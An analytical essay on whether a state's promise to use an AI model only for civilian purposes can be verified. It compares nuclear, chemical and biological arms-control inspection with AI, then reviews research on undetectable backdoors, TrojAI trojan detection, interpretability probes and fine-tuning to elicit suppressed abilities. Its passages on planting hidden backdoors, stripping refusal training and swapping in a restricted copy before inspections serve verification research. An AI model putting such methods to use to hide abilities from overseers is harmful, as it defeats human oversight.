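By the end of May 1991 both countries had eliminated all the missiles they had declared under the INF Treaty. Inspectors kept using the neutron detectors under later treaties to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that Russian specialists examined a newer model of the equipment for 30 days as part of the approval process. Inspection rights under the INF Treaty lapsed in 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it with a new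 missile rather than a disguised SS-20.

The neutron test suited its task unusually well. It measured a difference between the permitted and the banned missile that the owner could not switch off, and it revealed little about the design of either. A data centre's power use and heat can also be measured, but they depend on how hard the chips are working and would be the same for a hospital's request and an army's. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues more generally that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on each side can validate, and that AI has no equivalent. Reading the requests or examining the weights would be State B's counterpart to opening the canister, and it is the intrusion State A most wants to avoid.

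### Bombers and submarines converted from nuclear roles

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until February 2026, raised a question closer to the one a restricted AI model raises. Each side could deploy up to 700 missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. Either side could remove a bomber or launch tube from the count by making it incapable of nuclear use.

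The United States removed the nuclear capability from about 30 of its 76 B-52 bombers and disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of 14 submarines, 56 tubes in all. On the submarines, workers removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the tubes shut. According to a Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, technicians working on the bombers took out a switch and a connection box for nuclear weapons, fitted a plate where the switch had been, removed cable connectors and capped the wires.

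Russia objected that the changes were too easy to undo. In October 2018, TASS reported, its foreign ministry said it could not verify that the 56 tubes and 41 B-52s could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The larger number of bombers may include aircraft in storage. The United States answered that the treaty did not require irreversible changes, and that Russian inspectors could come back to check for as long as it was in force. Both sides had a case, because the treaty allowed the method the Americans had used on the tubes but also said that the other party must be able to confirm the result.

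Later estimates indicated how much time and money it would take to reverse the conversions. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) gives that price for about 30 aircraft, or about $150,000 each. An official called the work "relatively easy", though the Air Force expected it to take until 2029. In July 2025, Congress provided $62 million to reopen the submarines' missile tubes once the treaty had expired. FAS's *The Aftermath* estimates that this will take several months, if not years.

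Five days after the treaty lapsed, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. But *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an October article by a US Navy officer, still counts 20 working tubes on each submarine. The Air Force says it can convert the whole B-52 fleet if the president orders it.

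These conversions were therefore cheap but slow to reverse, because a bomber has to visit a depot and a submarine has to return to port. That delay made the conversions useful. Inspectors could count the aircraft and see that the box was missing. Nuclear-capable B-52s also carry two antennas that anyone can see from outside.

The American argument that reversible changes are acceptable if inspectors can return would not work for a model with refusal training. A's army could remove the refusals in minutes for tens of dollars, use the model for three months, and put the restricted copy back on the morning of B's next visit. Because a model, unlike a B-52, can be copied, the army could also leave the inspected copy alone and change another one.

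Russia stopped all inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials could still judge that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits by a large amount, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. They relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, which can detect missile silos but cannot show who uses a data centre.

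### The hope of "denatured" explosives

The first serious plan for controlling atomic energy contained an almost exact forerunner of unlearning. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international authority run every dangerous activity, such as making large amounts of pure plutonium, and license the safe ones to individual countries. People usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who led the work.

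The plan needed a way to make nuclear fuel safe enough to hand out. Its consultants believed that uranium-235 and plutonium could be "denatured" so that they would still run a reactor but "not readily lend themselves to the making of atomic explosives". A Time article from the period called this statement the plan's "heart & soul".

Denaturing means mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, whose atoms have a different mass but behave the same way chemically. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two, so separating them takes an enrichment plant, which in 1946 meant a huge works like the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

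Within two weeks of the report's publication, officials were correcting the public's impression of denaturing. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, convened its leading scientists to review how much safety denaturing provided. The State Department (1946) then announced that the report had never claimed that control "based solely on denaturing could provide adequate safety", and that such a claim would be untrue. The scientists estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. They warned against counting on even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plant already existed.

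The plan failed for political reasons. The United States took a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946, the Soviet Union rejected it, and nobody set up the authority. The technical idea had mixed success. Denaturing plutonium gave much less protection than its supporters hoped. The United States confirmed this in 1962 by exploding a device made with the impure kind of plutonium that power reactors produce. Uranium was a better candidate, because most power stations run on fuel containing less than 5% uranium-235, which nobody can use in a bomb without enriching it further. But enrichment technology improved, and a modern centrifuge plant is much smaller and harder to spot than Oak Ridge was.

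Like unlearning, denaturing was supposed to spoil a material for weapons and leave it useful for everything else. How well either method works depends on how hard it is to reverse, which can change after the material or model has left its maker. Neither does much to stop an owner who has kept untreated material or an untreated copy of the model.

Most of the differences between denaturing and unlearning make unlearning less promising. According to the 1946 statement, denaturing was possible because a bomb and a reactor depend to some extent on different properties of the material. Military and civilian uses of a model depend largely on the same skills, which is why Proud and Fram found it hard to remove Perl from a model without damaging neighbouring skills.

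A cheating state also has a smaller share of the work left to do with AI than with uranium. Making ordinary reactor fuel takes about two-thirds of the effort needed to make weapons-grade uranium, so the state must still do the remaining third, in a plant that inspectors can look for. In the DETER experiments, the most resistant model caught up on the missing subject after further training equal to about 0.01% of pretraining. A's army could do that training on a few chips, without a special plant.

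In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that installations using denatured nuclear material "might also be regarded as safe" if they had some supervision. The equivalent for AI would be to use unlearning to gain time for inspectors, but an edit that fine-tuning reverses within minutes gains them almost no time.

### How nuclear inspectors keep accounts

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty took the other approach and put the material itself under inspection. States without nuclear weapons promised not to make any, and in return could have reactors for peaceful purposes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these states have not diverted nuclear material. Each year recently, the agency has made about 3,000 inspections and other field visits and spent about €150 million on this work, or about €50,000 per visit.

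Its basic method is bookkeeping. A plant reports how much material it has, the inspectors weigh and sample some of it, and the agency calculates the material unaccounted for:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock the plant finds at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should have 110 kg. If it finds 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for, and the inspectors must decide whether someone took it or the scales were slightly off.

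The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium with nearly any mixture of isotopes, so denaturing plutonium (changing the mixture to make it harder to use in a weapon) has almost no effect on the threshold. The agency also sets timeliness goals for detecting a diversion, based roughly on how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts.

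| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium (as a pure compound) | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Bookkeeping alone is too imprecise for a very large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore adds cameras and tamper-evident seals, and it checks the layout of the building during and after construction. If the seal on a store is unbroken and the camera recorded nobody entering, inspectors can still rely on last month's count.

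Neither the accounting nor the deadlines transfer well to model weights. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the material unaccounted for would still be zero. And if B timed its inspections to how long A needs for conversion, as the IAEA does, it would have to inspect every few minutes when a model is protected by refusal training or unlearning, which only continuous monitoring could achieve.

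### What inspectors missed in Iraq

For its first decades, the nuclear inspection system focused on what states declared. Iraq had signed the treaty and accepted inspections of its declared reactors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been building an undeclared programme to enrich uranium, partly at the research centre they had been visiting. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

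The shock led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit nearly any location. Inspectors wipe surfaces to pick up particles of nuclear material, which can reveal work that has since stopped. They also compare a state's explanations with other records. Syria, for example, said it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for hospital treatment rooms. But the shipping documents gave the use as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

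Baker finds that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems, including IAEA inspections with the Additional Protocol, have had no known major failures and detected the few known serious violations. However, a violation that everyone missed would not appear in the record. The older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although every weapons programme it missed was discovered or abandoned before producing a weapon.

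Inspectors have also depended on outsiders to tell them where to look. In 2002, for example, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. The IAEA then carried out inspections and found that Iran had violated its obligations (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

The AI equivalent of Iraq's second programme would be a data centre that A does not declare. The largest data centres would be hard to hide, but an army that only wanted to run a finished model would need far less equipment. EdgeRunner's military model fits on a laptop. A model also would not leave particles on the furniture of a room where someone had used it.

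### India's civilian and military reactors

India shows what inspectors can achieve when a state openly keeps both a civilian and a military nuclear programme. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Long before it openly kept both programmes, Canada supplied it with a research reactor, and the United States with heavy water to run it, on the understanding that India would use them only for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in the device it exploded in 1974, but it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise.

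Under an agreement with the United States, India published a plan in 2006 to divide its nuclear industry into civilian and military parts. India would place 14 of the 22 power reactors it was operating or building under permanent IAEA inspection by 2014. The plan exempted the other eight, along with India's fast breeder reactors, which can produce large amounts of plutonium. India also reserved the right to decide whether each future reactor would be civilian. In exchange, the main nuclear exporters agreed in 2008 to sell it fuel and technology.

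Inspectors can confirm that fuel in the 14 reactors stays in civilian use, which is all India promised. They have no right to enter the other reactors. Critics also pointed out that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for military use, so the civilian program could help the military one without any material moving between them.

Separate deployments of a model would have both weaknesses. Even if B could inspect the civilian deployment, A could use the income from it to pay for military chips and engineers, and could add an improvement it developed for hospitals to the military version the same day.

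The separation would also be weaker for AI than for reactors. An Indian reactor can be on one list or the other, and moving fuel between reactors on different lists requires lorries and casks and leaves a gap in the accounts. Someone could transfer a model over a cable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

Inspectors used to live beside three missile assembly plants in the Soviet Union and the United States and check every departing object large enough to contain a banned missile. They could ignore anything smaller, but inspectors guarding against the removal of an AI model would have to look for storage devices that fit in a pocket.

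### Chemicals defined by their purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for a rule about purposes. It treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, does not rely on a list of banned substances. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

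Chlorine shows why the drafters wanted a rule based on purpose. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, but armies used it to kill soldiers in 1915. A list of banned chemicals would either deprive waterworks of chlorine or, if it left chlorine out, permit its use as a weapon. The purpose rule allows chlorine for water treatment and bans it in weapons. It also covers new poisons made as weapons, even if they appear on no list.

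The convention also has lists, called schedules, that help inspectors decide where to go. They rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them. The limits are tightest for sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and lighter for phosgene, a former battlefield gas now used to make plastics. Companies declare production above set amounts, and before the pandemic the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspected about 240 industrial sites a year, out of several thousand. A member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

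The OPCW confirmed in July 2023 that its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Syria is the clearest failure. It joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but its forces later attacked people with chlorine and sarin. Wasil and colleagues note that Syria also failed to comply with inspections and lost some of its rights as a member. The rule that defines chemical weapons by their purpose made the chlorine attacks plainly illegal, but it could not have helped an inspector examining the cylinders beforehand to tell whether the chlorine was meant for an attack.

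A civilian-only rule for AI could use the same division of labour. It could ban all military use, including uses nobody has thought of yet, while giving inspectors a shorter list of things to check, such as large data centres and links to weapons. This would avoid some of the trouble of defining military tasks in advance.

The test of types and quantities is harder to copy. A company that makes a few kilograms of a dangerous chemical for research is visibly in a different business from one that makes hundreds of tonnes. It is hard to infer a general-purpose model's use from its type, and counting copies of its weights doesn't help, since one copy can serve any number of users. Counting chips helps somewhat. If A's hospitals and freight companies needed only 40% of the declared chips, B could ask what the other 60% were used for. But B would detect only heavy military use this way, because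 the computing for an army's timetables could fit within the 40%.

### Biological weapons and the lack of inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines its ban by purpose. It prohibits biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no standing inspection system. Members consult one another, share some information voluntarily and hold review conferences.

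The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to Wasil and colleagues, the programme went undetected under the convention until defectors exposed it. They add that the United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it might reveal companies' proprietary information.

Vaynman and Volpe gave modern biology and chemistry the same scores for distinguishability and integration, so those scores don't explain why only chemistry has inspectors. One plausible reason is the quantity of material involved. A militarily useful chemical stockpile weighs many tonnes, takes a sizeable plant to make, and is hard to hide or replace. A laboratory can keep a few vials of bacteria and grow a large amount from them on demand, so an inspector who finds no stockpile has learned little. Politics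 and the interests of drug companies surely mattered too.

Model weights resemble bacteria more than chemicals in that their owner can keep a single copy and make as many more as there are computers to run them. This is discouraging, because biology is the field where governments have achieved the least verification.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 argues that control was feasible because nobody could make atomic explosives on any scale without uranium. If the energy could have come from "clay or iron", the problem would have been "vastly more difficult". Here is how the two main ingredients of a running AI system compare with plutonium.

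| | Plutonium | Model weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a state gets more | Runs a reactor and a separation plant | Copies a file | Buys from a few manufacturers |
| What the owner notices after a theft | Material is missing | Nothing is missing | Chips are missing |
| How much matters | 8 kg | One copy | One for a small model, many thousands to train a leading one |
| What inspectors can detect | Radiation and stray particles | Nothing outside a computer | Buildings, power use and sales records |
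| Can the owner use it up or wear it out? | Yes | No | Yes, over several years |

Model weights are therefore close to the clay and iron of the 1946 warning. Chips are closer to uranium, because few companies can make them, they have serial numbers, and a leading training run needs so many that it is hard to hide. But manufacturers have already sold very large numbers of advanced chips without tracking them as the IAEA tracks plutonium, so a count would have to begin with the chips already in use.

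An inventory of chips also reveals less about their purpose than an inventory of uranium does. The degree of enrichment is evidence of what uranium is for, since ordinary power stations do not need weapons-grade material. But an army and a hospital can use the same chip at the same settings, so B could have a perfect register of A's chips and still not know what A was running on them.

### Lessons that researchers draw for AI

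Wasil and colleagues compared five arrangements, including the IAEA, the chemical and biological conventions, and the START treaties. They conclude that verification is essential, and that states will probably accept more intrusion when they think the danger is greater. They also recommend rewarding members, as the IAEA and the OPCW do by supporting peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry. Five cases cannot prove that inspections cause compliance, and Syria cheated under one of the strictest systems. But the comparison gives some reason to think that states would break a civilian-only promise without inspections, as happened with the biological convention, which has none.

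In a more detailed study, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. Three of these tools illustrate the range of the findings.

The most feasible measure is a database of public information. At the IAEA, software gathers news reports, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking what it finds. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without asking any government. Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible, because AI companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks. The least feasible measure is a full inventory, in which data centres would list all their hardware for an international body, because no such body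 has the power to demand one.

This ranking orders the tools by how easily someone could introduce them, which is almost the reverse of how much B could prove with them. A public database could have caught ChatBIT, because its makers published a paper, but it would miss an army that published nothing. Nuclear safeguards are built on an inventory. The AI version lists chips, servers and cooling systems but not weights, presumably because a list of files would not show whether other copies existed. Krawec recommends combining public sources, voluntary disclosures and independent measurements so that each can expose errors in the others, as the barite shipments did in Syria.

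Baker, the most optimistic, considers rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips with built-in monitoring mechanisms, and argues that suitable preparation could reduce the main difficulties to ones that states have managed before. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear power facilities were, and the superpowers even told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles, so disclosing the location of data centres is conceivable. By rough calculation, direct inspection would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. But the preparations are substantial, and include developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them.

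That conclusion covers less than A has promised. One of Baker's sample rules would stop a training run if the model became too good at cyberattacks. An inspector could in principle check this by examining the run and testing the model. A's promise concerns how people use a finished model, possibly on a small number of chips. Baker's argument therefore gives much stronger support to an agreement on large training runs than to a civilian-only agreement.

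Baker also advises starting with a limited verification system that states can expand quickly, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones, and the IAEA began with research reactors. A and B could start by exchanging lists of large data centres and allowing a few visits.

The nuclear system improved partly because its worst failure was discovered. After Iraq lost a war, inspectors searched the country, and governments agreed to stricter rules once they saw what the old ones had missed. A secret military copy of A's model would leave no half-built factory for inspectors to find, so B might mistake a weak system for a successful one for much longer and have less evidence to support demands for a better one.

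## Whether inspectors can find a hidden ability in a model

State B's inspectors may never learn of a secret military copy of State A's model, but they could examine the copy that A declares. Suppose A lets B's engineers examine a model it uses for hospitals and freight. The engineers want to know whether the model can do military work that it refuses or seems unable to do. What they can find out depends partly on how much A shows them.

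### What each level of access could show

With black-box access, the most limited kind, the engineers can only question the model and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers connect. A could also hand over the training data and the records of the training run. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that an inspector with the full description of a model can repeat any check that someone with black-box access could make.

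| What A provides | What B can do with it | What B could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Test the model and score its replies | Which abilities it displays and how often it refuses |
| Weights and architecture | Run the model without outside filters, fine-tune copies and examine its inner workings | Whether it has a suppressed ability, if B's methods bring it out |
| Training data and records | Search the data for military material and check that the recorded training produces this model | Which documents the model learned from |

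B would need the architecture as well as the weights, because hidden behaviour built into the architecture can survive complete retraining (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, 2025).

At every level, a successful test proves more than a failed one. If the model produces a correct firing plan and luck cannot explain it, the model has that ability. If it fails, the ability may be missing, or B may have asked in the wrong way. Further failures make B more confident only about questions like those it has tried. For example, if 3,000 questions drawn at random from a large collection reveal no military ability, B can be about 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions in the collection would reveal any. But if the model displays the ability only when a request contains a particular phrase, and no question in the collection contains it, B would not find the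 ability even by asking every question.

Even if inspectors find a hidden ability, it may be little evidence of military use, because civilian users need many of the same abilities as an army. It makes sense to look only for hidden abilities that civilian users don't need, such as knowing the design details of a weapon.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases inspectors cannot find what a developer has hidden, however cleverly they test. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to build a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision on an application by slightly altering its details. The bank can easily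 measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but almost certainly none of them would activate the backdoor.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell a model with one from an honestly trained model. Writing h for the honest model and h̃ for the backdoored one, the condition is

P(T flags h̃) − P(T flags h) ≈ 0 for every efficient test T

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. This rules out trying every possible key, which would take far too long.

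The theorem has two parts. One applies to any classifier and concerns inspectors with black-box access. It assumes only that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse, as most of modern cryptography does. Under that assumption, a developer can plant a backdoor so that these inspectors cannot find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. An inspector with the weights might notice the mechanism, because this method does not disguise it, but still could not work out an input that activates it.

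The other part concerns inspectors who have all the weights and the training data. It covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The proof for one kind assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the other assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a particular kind of faint pattern in random data. The dishonest developer can use the agreed training program and data, and tamper only with the random numbers.

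This second result does not cover leading language models, which have many layers and learn the weights in nearly all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the original proof avoids the complications of passing a signal through several layers. The theorem also concerns a mechanism that changes a classifier's decision, whereas B is worried about a body of military knowledge. It therefore does not prove that A could hide such knowledge from engineers who hold the weights. But a general-purpose model can do a classifier's job, so the first result does show that no method of questioning is guaranteed to find every hidden behaviour in such a model.

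### Extensions and defences

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves similar results for some networks with many layers. Someone with the backdoor's key can take any input and produce a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, which could make a security system miss something. Even with all the weights and unlimited computing power, an inspector could do only slightly better than guessing at whether the backdoor was there. The result holds only if the first layer consists of random weights that training never changes, and the later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs. The paper also reports a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where someone without the key could achieve more than the key's owner.

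In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues proved that a developer who obfuscates the finished model can plant a backdoor that even an inspector with the weights cannot detect, whatever the training method. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can understand how it works. The researchers extended the idea to language models by adding an assumption. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. B could also refuse to certify any obfuscated model.

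*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) finds limits on what a developer can hide. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, so the model must learn from those examples which inputs activate the backdoor. An inspector with the weights and equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same thing, so the developer cannot install a pattern that is too hard for the inspector to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. But B would have to obtain examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and the result does not cover a developer who edits the weights directly, as A could.

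An inspector may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands. Suppose a program adds whole numbers, starting again from zero after some maximum, but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. The total is still *x* + *y*, but each request involves random numbers, so an error planted for a particular sum rarely matters. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), and repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

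This method works because addition has a simple structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks in which the right answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Translation and military planning have no such formula. Similarly, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which defines defence differently, shows that with limited computing power, defending against a backdoor can be easier than learning the task from scratch, but is impossible for classes of functions complex enough to allow obfuscation.

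### TrojAI's blind tests

These theorems concern carefully constructed backdoors, and cruder ones may be much easier to find. The largest test of this was TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its results.

The US standards agency NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models and planted a trojan, or backdoor, in about half. The models included image classifiers, text analysers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, towards the end of the programme, language models with up to 9 billion weights. In each round, research teams received models labelled as having a trojan or not, and used them to build a detector that would estimate the probability that a model contained one. NIST then ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen, using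 computers with no network connection.

The teams mainly used two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to find the input, or trigger, that causes it. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew larger.

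The table shows some of the trigger inversion scores. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.50 and a perfect detector 1.00. The full list covers 17 rounds but omits many others, so it probably overstates how well the method works.

| Kind of model | Date of round | Best score | Lowest listed score |
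|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Question-answering models | September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | one team listed |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | one team listed |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | one team listed |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even if a detector scores well, most of its alarms could be false when trojans are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 500 of 1,000 models have trojans, as in TrojAI, the detector flags 450 of them and 50 clean models, so 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 have trojans, it flags 9 of them and 99 clean models, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI, partly because clean models also learn exploitable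 shortcuts, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow. Such a shortcut could lead B to wrongly accuse A of breaking a treaty.

### Unfamiliar trojans

The detectors often did worse on trojans unlike those they were built to find. NIST tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors from the middle round did well on that round but poorly on the other two. Another team's did well on the middle and first rounds, but neither team's did well on the last. The second team's detectors from the last round still worked on the first and were tolerable on the middle one, so experience with more kinds of trojan helped. These tests covered only image classifiers, and moving from images to language took the teams a lot of extra work.

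Detectors can also do worse when trojans are less reliable. In the main language-model round, every trojan worked more than 95% of the time when triggered, and four teams detected them with a perfect score. When researchers ran the same detectors on 12 language models whose trojans worked less often, some scores fell to roughly chance. In an earlier test on question-answering models, the median drop was less than 0.05. The larger drop may therefore be specific to language models or to the small 12-model test.

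The perfect scores for language models are less impressive than they look, because the test set in that round contained only 12 models and each trojan used a fixed phrase to produce a fixed reply. Purdue University's winning detector, BAIT, searches for such a reply word by word. On a larger set of 125 language models, most of which the team had prepared itself, BAIT averaged 0.98, while five adapted older methods averaged 0.61. But a hidden ability to plan an attack would produce a different answer to each question, so BAIT would have no fixed reply to find.

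Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models because there are so many possible text inputs and newer attacks are subtler. This seems to conflict with four perfect scores, unless it refers to larger models and subtler trojans than the programme tested. Reese and colleagues also found that nobody can be certain of having removed a trojan completely, even after finding it.

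B would face a harder task than the TrojAI teams, who had labelled examples from each round and knew that about half of the models had trojans. B would have one very large model, perhaps no clean version to compare it with, and no idea what kind of behaviour to look for.

### What interpretability can contribute

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. One of its simplest tools is a linear probe, which calculates a single score from the list of numbers that one of the model's layers produces. Researchers build the probe from two groups of examples, here texts that activated a trojan and texts that did not. They average the lists in each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, and the probe scores a new text by how far its list lies along that direction.

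In TrojAI's tests on 40 language models, the best probe for each trojan had a median score of 0.993, on the same scale as the detectors. Most probes worked well from about the fourth of 32 layers onwards, so the trojan was detectable in the models' internal states long before the answer appeared. The average score was 0.998 for trojans trained to respond immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for those trained to respond at any later point.

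However, the researchers already knew every trigger and used the triggers to build the probes. B would not know what to look for. It could build a probe for a subject such as artillery, but a signal from that probe would not show that the model contained much knowledge of artillery. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for example, could still recognise medical text though they had learned very little medicine.

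Methods that need no labelled examples are less reliable. Reese and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, which are designed to split a model's internal state into meaningful features, struggled to isolate trojans without such examples. Findings can also be hard to interpret. In one competition, a team used image-generating AI to turn the triggers it had recovered from an image classifier into pictures. Survey participants then tried to identify each trigger from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92% of the time and a fork 85%, but an apple only 3%, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

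An arms inspection also has to produce evidence that the other side's experts will accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that methods for reverse-engineering neural networks are not mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. If B accused A based on a probe of the model's internals, A's scientists could offer another explanation for the same numbers. These methods would be more useful for helping B decide what to test. If an odd internal signal led B to a question that made the model reveal a weapon design, the model's answer would be evidence that both sides could check.

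### Fine-tuning as an inspection

If B has a copy of the weights, it can try to bring out a suppressed ability by training the model a little further. B's engineers could write two sets of questions about the same military subject, with no facts in common. They would fine-tune a copy of the model on the first set and test it on the second. If its score rose from 25% to 80%, for example, the facts in the second set were probably already in the weights, since the fine-tuning could not have added them. To check that the test can distinguish a suppressed ability from a missing one, the engineers would also run it on a model that was never trained on the subject and on one that was trained on it and then trained to refuse questions about it.

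A poor score would be harder to interpret, because B might have used the wrong examples, settings or amount of training. Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows which kinds of modification an evaluator must try and which are redundant, and that trying them all would cost too much. Evaluators also have little past practice to build on. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

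How fast a model learns is not reliable evidence either, since Rosati and colleagues showed that rewriting a model's weights can change its learning speed without changing its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network has an equivalent of similar size that gives the same answers and that ordinary fine-tuning does not change at all. B would notice if training had no effect, and could reasonably refuse to certify such a model, but it would still not know what hidden abilities the model had.

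B can also test the model only with the methods it has at the time of the inspection. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised models well above their advertised abilities. A model could therefore pass an honest inspection and turn out to be more capable a few months later, when someone finds a better way to use it.

### Proofs about training data

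B might learn more from how A made the model than from the model itself. With a complete record of the training, B could check that running the recorded program on the recorded data produces exactly that model, and then search the data for military documents. Casper and colleagues describe research on cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show how it trained a model while keeping the details private. In principle, A could prove that it had filtered its data in an agreed way without showing B any patient records.

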